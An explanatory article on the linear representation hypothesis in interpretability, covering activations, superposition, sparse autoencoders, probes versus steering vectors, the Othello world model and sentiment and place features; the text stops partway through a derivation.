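# The linear representation hypothesis and its alternatives: how neural networks represent features

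## Activations, feature directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

An artificial neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into long lists of numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that each property of the input that the network encodes, such as the language of the text or the mention of a dog, corresponds to one fixed direction in the space of those lists. Much of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, relies on this conjecture, because many of its methods work by finding such directions. In one rival account, a concept such as the day of the week occupies a curve, and in others the basic units are flat-sided regions or solids. The debate has mostly concerned language models, and its vocabulary comes from the transformer, the design that nearly all of them use.

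### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each of its layers, the model computes a vector of fixed length for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small models including Pythia-70M, in which an activation has 512 numbers. In Pythia-410M, it has 1,024. Each activation is a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with as many dimensions as the activation has numbers.

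In a transformer, the activations of one token form a running sum called the residual stream. The sum starts as an embedding, a vector the model looks up for the token, and each layer adds two more vectors, one from an attention block and one from a feedforward block. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) base their whole description of the transformer on the residual stream, a perspective they credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

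The feedforward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's activation by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function's outputs are the block's neurons.

Attention carries information from one token to another. An attention block has several heads. For the current token *i* and each token *j* up to and including it, a head computes a score that measures how well a "query" vector from *i* matches a "key" vector from *j*. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head also computes a "value" vector *v* for each token, and takes their weighted average:

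output for token *i* = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with every aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1

This kind of average is a convex combination. Another matrix maps the average into the residual stream, where the contributions of all the heads add up.

### Directions, probes and steering

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special significance. If you applied any invertible linear transformation to the stream and undid it in the weights that follow, you would have the same model with different coordinates, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains for word embeddings. Researchers therefore look at directions. In the classic example, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty.

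A feature direction, then, is a fixed vector *w* whose coefficient *f* gives the strength of a feature. Several features at once produce the activation

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Only this step is linear. How strongly a feature such as "written in French" applies to a passage may be a very complicated function of the text, and Elhage and colleagues expect such functions to be almost always nonlinear.

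To find out whether an activation carries a particular feature, a researcher can collect activations for inputs with known labels (French or not French) and fit a linear function, called a linear probe, that predicts the label from the activation. A good probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, as a reason for caution, that even networks with random, untrained weights make a broad range of properties linearly readable.

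To get evidence that a network uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on its activations. Steering means changing an activation during the forward pass, the computation from input to output, and observing the effect on the output. A steering vector is a vector added to the activation to do this, often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations from the average position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", and the probabilities of the related output tokens changed smoothly along the way.

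Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't need labels or interventions. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the first two or three components gives a picture of a space that people can't visualise directly, and most published plots of activations come from PCA. But PCA returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, so it can't give each feature its own direction if the network encodes more features than that.

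### Superposition

Researchers came to suspect that networks encode more features than they have dimensions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. There are then too many features for each to have its own neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*.

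Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the cost. Place three vectors of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's vector and applying ReLU, a common nonlinearity in neural networks that replaces negative values with zero.

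| Feature strengths | Activation | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the overlap produces false readings of −0.5 on the other two, but ReLU removes them, so recovery is exact. When two are active at full strength, each reduces the other's reading by half. If one of the two is at most half as strong as the other, as in the third row, its reading drops to zero. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is identical to the one for an empty input, so no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart. The unwanted effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference.

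Interference in the triangle does little harm when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because they are seldom on at the same time. Suppose that each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability *p*, independently of the others. Giving two features an axis each and dropping the third leaves an expected squared error of *p*. The triangle with ReLU makes errors only when two or three features are on at once, and its expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. At p = 0.5, the triangle is slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5. At p = 0.01, its error is about 0.00015 against 0.01, better by a factor of 66.

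This tradeoff is worthwhile only with the nonlinearity. Without ReLU, a single active feature leaves errors of −0.5 on the two others, and the triangle's expected error rises to 1.5p + 1.5p², which for every value of *p* is worse than the error from dropping a feature.

Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the networks gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and ignored the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, they represented all five, as a pentagon. For three features of equal importance and sparsity, the best layout is the equilateral triangle of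 the example above. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers know a toy network's features in advance, but they don't know a language model's feature directions or how many there are. To find these directions, they train a small separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a large collection of activations. SAEs are based on sparse coding, an idea from work on natural images in the 1990s. Cunningham and colleagues were among those who brought it to language models in 2023.

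An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a list *z* of non-negative numbers, one for each of its units, or latents. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here *E* and *D* are matrices and *b* and *c* are constant offsets, all four of them learned. Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of *E*), which detects, and a decoder vector (a column of *D*, written dᵢ), which rebuilds. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary. Training minimises the loss

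‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which encourages sparsity, and the researcher sets λ to balance the two. The decoder vectors usually have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could shrink the latents and lengthen the vectors, which would lower the penalty without making the latents sparser.

The reading procedure for the triangle is an encoder of this form. It has three latents, encoder vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃, and zero offsets. Using the same three vectors in the decoder gives an SAE that perfectly reconstructs every activation in which a single feature is active. PCA on the same data would return two perpendicular axes and miss the three features.

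Real dictionaries are much larger. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the much smaller dictionaries of Cunningham and colleagues, one latent was active only on apostrophes, though not on all of them (other latents covered apostrophes in other contexts). When the researchers subtracted its contribution from the residual stream, the main effect was to make the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as we would expect if the model uses this feature to write "let's". SAEs still reconstruct activations imperfectly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest SAE, the model's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

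Several versions of the SAE are in use, and they differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 version uses the penalty above, which also pulls all active latents towards zero. The TopK version of Gao and colleagues has no penalty; it keeps the *k* largest latents for each activation, 32 for example, and sets the others to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the *n* × *k* largest latents across a batch of *n* activations, so one activation may get a single latent and another more than eighty.

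The Matryoshka version changes the reconstruction term instead. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) divides the dictionary into nested parts and adds up their reconstruction errors. The smallest part contains only the first few latents, each larger part includes the smaller ones, and the largest is the full dictionary. Training optimises each part to reconstruct the activation on its own. General features tend to end up in the early latents and specialised ones in the later latents. This method doesn't specify how to enforce sparsity, so it can be combined with the other versions, as *Mind the Tail* (2026) does with L1, TopK and BatchTopK on activations of an image model.

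All of these versions use the same form of decoder, which builds in an assumption about the network. For any activation, the decoder outputs an offset plus a few vectors from a fixed list, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that every activation is a sparse linear combination of unknown vectors, and then try to recover those vectors. Bhalla and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as an account of how a network would generate activations from features, and the SAE as an attempt to reverse that process.

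*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of encoder narrows the assumption further. A latent in an L1 autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, fits concepts that differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions.

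A good reconstruction doesn't confirm that a network builds its activations from a few fixed directions, either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with just one active latent, by having decoder vectors everywhere in the space. This would work for any activations, however the network produced them.

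## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims, the best known being that a network's representation is a weighted sum of feature directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found five papers up to 2022 that used the phrase, three of them about something unrelated, and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis only to justify a linear method, often relying on results about a different version of it.

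### Displacement, reading and intervention

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims about a concept such as gender or language. The first, which they call the subspace version, concerns displacements. Take pairs of inputs or words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman". The claim is that the vectors *h* and *h′* for every such pair satisfy

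h′ − h = αv, with α > 0

where *v* is the same for all pairs and α may vary from pair to pair.

The measurement version of the hypothesis holds if a linear probe, which is a linear function of the activation, gives the log-odds of the concept. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the concept applies to the probability that it doesn't. The intervention version holds if adding some fixed vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output without changing other concepts.

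A linear probe can succeed even when the displacement between paired activations varies. Suppose two English sentences have activations (0, 0) and (0, 5), and their French translations have (1, 0) and (3, 9). A vertical line at 0.5 separates the languages perfectly, but the displacements are (1, 0) and (3, 4), which point in different directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this distinction for image models. Linear probes can separate concepts in many modern networks, but this is a weaker result than finding a direction that could be used to edit the concept.

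The claim about reading has a weaker and a stronger form, which *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes. In the weaker form, a flat boundary separates the activations where a feature is present from those where it is absent. In the stronger form, a linear function of the activations returns the feature's value to within a small error on every input. The next layer can compute with features that meet the stronger condition. For example, if linear functions return f₁ and f₂ as roughly 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) outputs roughly 1 when both features are present and roughly 0 otherwise. If the features are only separable, the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small, and there may be no feedforward block that makes "both present" separable in its output.

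### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues proved that their three versions are connected at the model's last layer. There, every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation *h*. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

log P(queen) / P(king) = h · (u_queen − u_king)

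where *u* stands for an output vector. So the displacement between the two output vectors is already a linear probe for gender. If all male–female pairs have parallel displacements, one direction works as a probe for all of them.

But the best vector for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering it. Imagine a model with two-dimensional activations and four words, whose output vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for the French "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The gender displacement is (1, 0) and the language displacement is (1, 1). Adding a vector to *h* changes the log-odds by its dot product with each displacement:

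| Vector added to the activation | Change in log-odds, "queen" over "king" | Change in log-odds, "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

The vector (1, 0) measures gender correctly, but adding it also pushes the model towards French. The vector that changes only gender is (1, −1).

An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles, such as the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues use a different inner product to relate a concept's reading vector to its steering vector. They call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. A causal inner product makes the output displacements of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal. They prove that, given enough such concepts, this inner product converts each concept's reading vector into its steering vector.

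To estimate it, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a causally separable one. This narrows down the possible inner products without singling one out. They choose the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

Here *C* is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. The steering vector for a concept with displacement *g* is C⁻¹g. In the four-word example, this gives (4, −4) for gender, the same direction as (1, −1) in the table.

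Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA-2, using pairs of words for 27 concepts. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the pairs' displacements lined up with a common direction much better than those of random word pairs. When they added the gender vector to the final activation for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and with the largest multiple of the vector, "king" dropped out of the top five. As expected, adding the gender vector did not change the log-odds of "King" against "king".

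They also found that most causally separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product. This is weaker evidence than the steering result, because Lee and colleagues cite work by Golechha and others showing that random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance can make vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability. A more basic limit is that the proofs apply only to the last layer. Most empirical studies find the clearest linear encodings in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

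### Why a probe and a steering vector are different objects

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the difference between reading and steering applies at every layer. A change of coordinates in the residual stream replaces every activation *h* with *Ah* for some invertible matrix *A*. This leaves the model the same if the later weights undo it. Under such a change, a displacement *v* becomes *Av*, but a probe *w* has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings.

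In the four-word example, the reading vector is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (1, −1). If *A* doubles the first coordinate, the steering vector becomes (2, −1) and the reading vector becomes (0.5, 0). Their dot product, which is the effect of this steering on this reading, stays at 1. The cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.71 to 0.89, though the model's behaviour has not changed. Papers often report this cosine as a measure of whether a probe and a steering vector represent "the same direction".

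The "group action" in the title is a rule for how an object transforms under a chosen set of coordinate changes. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently under all invertible coordinate changes is the one that sends every probe to zero. An inner product makes a nonzero conversion possible, but that conversion is consistent only under changes that preserve the inner product, or preserve it up to scale if only directions matter. On this view, Park and colleagues' inner product is an additional assumption about the model's geometry, and they state it openly.

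Yao and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what kind of object a feature is, how they computed it, what they are claiming about it, and which changes of coordinates would leave the claim true. In their main example, Arditi and colleagues studied how chat models refuse requests by computing the difference between two average activations. In one experiment they added this vector at its full length, so its length mattered. In another they scaled it to length one and removed the activations' component in that direction, so only the direction mattered. Both interventions worked, and the paper reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but say they concern different mathematical objects, so the combined conclusion is stronger than either result establishes.

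Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, since training produces one particular set of weights. But they think anyone who wants to generalise from such an angle must first show that it is stable across training runs. This requirement applies only to claims about geometry, since a steering experiment that changes the output as predicted doesn't depend on any angle.

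A direction that works for reading a feature can also fail for steering for a more practical reason. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a hypothetical layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to the current one. If *v* is the direction for toxic content, the layer's output has two directions for it, *v* for the current token and a transformed version of *v* for the previous token. A probe trained on harmless closing words might find only the transformed version, while the model's next word depends mostly on *v*. Subtracting the probe's vector would then have little effect on the next word. The paper also cites several reports in which the best vectors for predicting and for steering a model differed.

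### A sparse sum over a large dictionary

The claims so far concern one concept at a time. Sparse autoencoders rely on a claim about the whole activation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) defines it as follows. An activation *x* with *n* numbers satisfies the hypothesis if

x = Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_p d_p

for a dictionary *D* of *p* vectors of length one and a list of coefficients *z*, under three conditions:

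- Overcompleteness: *p* is much larger than *n*.
- Quasi-orthogonality: |dᵢ · dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of different vectors, where ε is small.
- Sparsity: at most *k* coefficients are non-zero, where *k* is much smaller than *p*.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the same conditions but asks only for approximate equality.

Without sparsity, the formula would exclude little, because a large dictionary can usually produce any activation if any number of coefficients can be nonzero. Quasi-orthogonality excludes the infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per activation, because a dictionary with vectors everywhere in the space has neighbours that are almost parallel. It also excludes the triangle of three features in two dimensions, where ε would have to be 0.5. But the definition doesn't set values for ε and *k*, so whether a network satisfies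 it depends partly on the values we choose.

The same dictionary also has to work for every input. Otherwise we could satisfy the formula for any activation by including that activation's direction in the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) requires one dictionary matrix for all inputs, with sparse and non-negative coefficients, and proves that such a system is "rigid" if the inputs are varied enough.

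A network could build its activations this way without making the features linearly readable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore separates linear representation (the activation is a linear function of the features) from linear accessibility (a linear function recovers each feature). The triangle represents its features linearly, but a linear reading of an absent feature can return −0.5, and removing this error requires a ReLU. Classical results show that if *k* of *m* features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to store them, as long as the decoding can be nonlinear.

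A plain sum also has no order. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same activation whichever animal is on top, so a network needs something more to distinguish the two scenes, such as separate vectors for "duck on top" and "duck underneath".

### Addition, scaling and features of several dimensions

"Features are directions" could mean that each feature is one-dimensional, or that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper had conflated the two. Olah considers linearity much more important and proposes two tests for it: composition as addition and intensity as scaling. Composition as addition means that the activation for two features together is the sum of their separate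 activations. Intensity as scaling means that making a feature stronger multiplies its vector by a larger number.

Neither test requires a feature to lie on a single line. Suppose a model places the days of the week around a circle, as some language models do. Moving around the circle changes the day, and moving outward from the origin along a day's ray makes that day more strongly present. As the intensity falls to zero, the circle shrinks to a point. This feature needs two dimensions but can pass both tests, provided its plane is nearly orthogonal to other features.

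An encoding fails the scaling test if distance from the origin determines *which* value is present. Lee and colleagues cite a concentric encoding of token position that Csordás and colleagues found in GRUs, an older type of network. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) raises a more ordinary possible exception, which it calls value-coding. Researchers can read a city's coordinates from a language model's activations with a linear map. But if position along a direction stands for longitude, doubling the coefficient gives a different place instead of representing the same place more strongly. The feature would then not be linear in Olah's sense, even though a linear probe could read it.

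Olah expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if some features turn out to have several dimensions. But he writes in a note for Anthropic that "it's back to the drawing board" if features fail the tests of addition and scaling.

### The strong and weak forms

The versions also differ in how many features they cover. Lee and colleagues, following Lewis Smith, distinguish a strong form, in which *all* features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which *some* are. A single clear counterexample refutes the strong form. Lee and colleagues count the circular representation of the days of the week as one. It is a counterexample if "direction" means a single line, but not under Olah's definition.

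The weak form is almost impossible to refute because it claims only that some features are represented linearly, so any counterexample can be counted among the others. One good example is enough to confirm it, but doesn't show whether the next feature or the next model will fit. Results can also depend on the choice of test data. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an early set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of analogies like king–queen and under 30% on a larger one.

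Their remedy is to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. A claim should name the model, the location in it (such as a layer), the feature and the distribution of inputs. It should also specify whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use. For formation, the feature is linearly represented if there are a matrix *W* and an offset *b* such that

average of loss(Wh + b, y) ≤ ε

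where *h* is the activation for an input, *y* is the feature's true value, and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. If the loss counts classification errors, this simply means that a linear probe reaches an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. For use, a specified intervention on the representation must change the model's output in the way that a change in the feature would.

The definition is meant to make such a claim falsifiable. The claim is also narrower than the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, because it covers one feature at a time and doesn't require features to add up to the whole activation.

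### A test case: the Othello model

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a transformer trained only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Nonlinear probes could recover the state of each tile (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes did poorly, so the model looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

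Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the tiles. Instead of black and white, they used "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The probes' accuracy across the model's eight layers was:

| Probe | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
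| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each tile at each point in the game gives 61.8%.

Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let *s* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when *m* and *s* are equal. To identify black discs, a linear score am + bs + c must be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding these scores gives 2c > 0. It must also be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which gives 2c < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a nonlinear one can. The ceiling of 75% fits this explanation. About 46% of tiles are empty on average over a full game, so a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73%.

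With a tolerance of 5%, the formation claim fails for "black" and holds for "mine" in the same model and on the same games. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what you take the features to be. This could be used to excuse any failed test by changing the features, but here the new labels also led to the testable prediction that adding the "mine" direction would make the model play as if the disc had changed sides.

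Nanda and colleagues tested it on 1,000 positions. They added the probe's vectors to the residual stream at every layer and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it, about as good as the 0.12 from a more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe. So the use claim holds as well. The same vectors worked for both reading and steering in this model, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

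The board doesn't account for everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the full board. The Othello model provides good evidence for linear reading and steering but none for an overcomplete dictionary, though claims about all three share the hypothesis's name. The probes use three vectors for each of 64 tiles, or 192 in all, and the activations have 512 dimensions, so these features would fit without superposition.

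## Evidence for linear features and explanations of why they form

### Word analogies

The oldest evidence for linear features comes from word vectors. Earlier systems learned one fixed vector for each word from large collections of text. To complete the analogy "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program computes king − man + woman and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, leaving out the three words in the question. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced BATS, a larger test than the standard Google one, with 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each. GloVe vectors that the researchers trained themselves scored 28.5% on BATS and 80.4% on the Google test, where more than half of the semantic questions are about capitals and their countries.

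Results varied widely between relations. GloVe and a simpler model built from counts of nearby words did well and badly on the same relations. With the best settings for each relation, the simpler model scored 79% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 25% on male–female pairs and 0% on animals and their shelters. Some failures may come from the method of picking an answer. For example, when the correct answer was the colour of a potato, this kind of model tended to return "potatoes". At best, analogies support the claim that some displacements are parallel. They can't show that a language model uses those displacements, because the vectors aren't part of one.

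### Probes for place and time

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran place names such as "Caspian Sea" through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation of the last token. They trained other probes to predict when a historical figure died, when a song, film or book came out, or when a headline appeared. For comparison, they also trained nonlinear probes with 256 neurons.

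The table gives their results for the 70-billion-parameter model. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions account for, measured on names the probe wasn't trained on. The last two columns are explained below.

| Dataset | R², linear | R², nonlinear | Error, block included | Error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
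| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probes did slightly better than the linear ones on three datasets and slightly worse on the other three, so a linear function could extract whatever the nonlinear probes could find.

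A linear probe could predict a city's approximate latitude even if the model had no latitude direction. Suppose the model had only a separate, orthogonal direction for each country. The probe could multiply each country's direction by that country's average latitude and add up the results. It would then assign every city its country's average latitude, which it would have learned from its training labels.

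To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one block of data left out at a time, such as a country or a century. They measured a name's error as the share of other names whose predicted positions were closer to its correct position than its own prediction was, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a century made almost no difference to the error. Leaving out a country more than doubled it, though it stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

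The probes show that place and time can be read from a model's activations, but the evidence that the model uses this information is weaker. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers found a neuron whose weights resembled the probe's direction for time. When they fixed its activation at different values and had the model complete sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for all three works tested (a song, a film and a book). Setting one of the corresponding neurons for place to zero worsened the model's predictions most at words such as "Europe".

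### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested more thoroughly whether models use such directions. They applied five methods to simple made-up film reviews to look for a direction that separates positive from negative text in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five resulting directions had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

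The main test swaps the sentiment of two texts and leaves the rest of their activations alone. If *w* is the sentiment direction, with length one, and *h* and *h′* are the activations for a positive and a negative review, the researchers replace *h* with

h + ((h′ − h) · w) w

The new activation has the negative review's component along *w* and is otherwise unchanged. One of the five methods, distributed alignment search, trains *w* so that this swap changes the output. In Pythia-1.4B, its direction reversed the model's judgement on all of the made-up reviews and on 53.5% of 460 pairs of phrases from real ones. The other four directions reversed it on 12% to 17% of the real pairs, and a random direction on 0.6%. Swapping the component in a plane or a three-dimensional space, instead of along a line, lowered the result to 49.0% and 39.4%, respectively.

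When the researchers deleted the sentiment direction from the activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real reviews, which is good evidence that it uses the direction. Deleting the direction only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%, which suggests that the model collects the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation.

Du, Shi and colleagues (October 2026) reported similar directions in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write positive and negative accounts of 221 events in eight styles, such as formal or child-friendly, and subtracted each negative text's activation from that of its positive counterpart. The average difference for new events had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the direction computed from the training events. But in a typical pair, that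 direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

Averaging explains most of this gap. If the direction accounts for 20% of the squared length in each pair, the cosine for a single pair is about 0.45. If the remainders are unrelated, they mostly cancel in an average over the test set's 132 tone pairs, and the cosine rises to about 0.98. A high cosine between averages is therefore weak evidence of how much of any one activation a direction explains.

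Du and colleagues could predict a text's tone from the remainders better than chance, so the remainders weren't just noise. This doesn't fit easily with the simplest linear account, in which the model just adds a tone vector to a sentiment vector. Both texts in a pair have the same tone, so under that account subtraction would remove it. The model may have more specific features, such as one for enthusiastic praise, or the two properties may not combine by addition. It's also possible that the vocabulary differences between GPT-4o's positive and negative texts depend on the tone. The model can use the remainders, since adding their tone components to Llama's activations moved its writing towards the intended tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons and preserved the requested sentiment in 98.7% of outputs.

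### The Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers chose place, time and sentiment in advance, but sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody specified. The best-known example is from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents, roughly 65% of which never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. One of the latents that did fire responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, and weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

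The activations show that the feature can be read, and steering provides evidence that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues recount that increasing this latent's activation made the model's writing turn towards the bridge. Later layers clearly respond to the direction, but steering doesn't measure how much the model relies on it in ordinary text about San Francisco. Measuring that would take a removal experiment like the one for sentiment. Templeton and colleagues also picked this latent because it was straightforward to interpret, and they say it isn't representative of the whole dictionary. The result supports the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, though steering along other directions often fails.

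### Linear structure from next-token prediction

Why would a network form such directions at all? Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive them from the way language models learn to predict the next token. They start with a simplified model of language:

- Every concept has two values, such as male and female.
- Each token corresponds to its own combination of concept values.
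- A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.
- The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the settled ones.

Each token's score is the dot product of a context vector *h* and a token vector *u*, as at a transformer's last layer. Training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct next token.

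The derivation begins with the equation for log-odds that Park and colleagues also used. Suppose the concepts are statistically independent and the network has learned the right probabilities. Then in every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of male against female have the same value *k*, whichever pair of words we look at:

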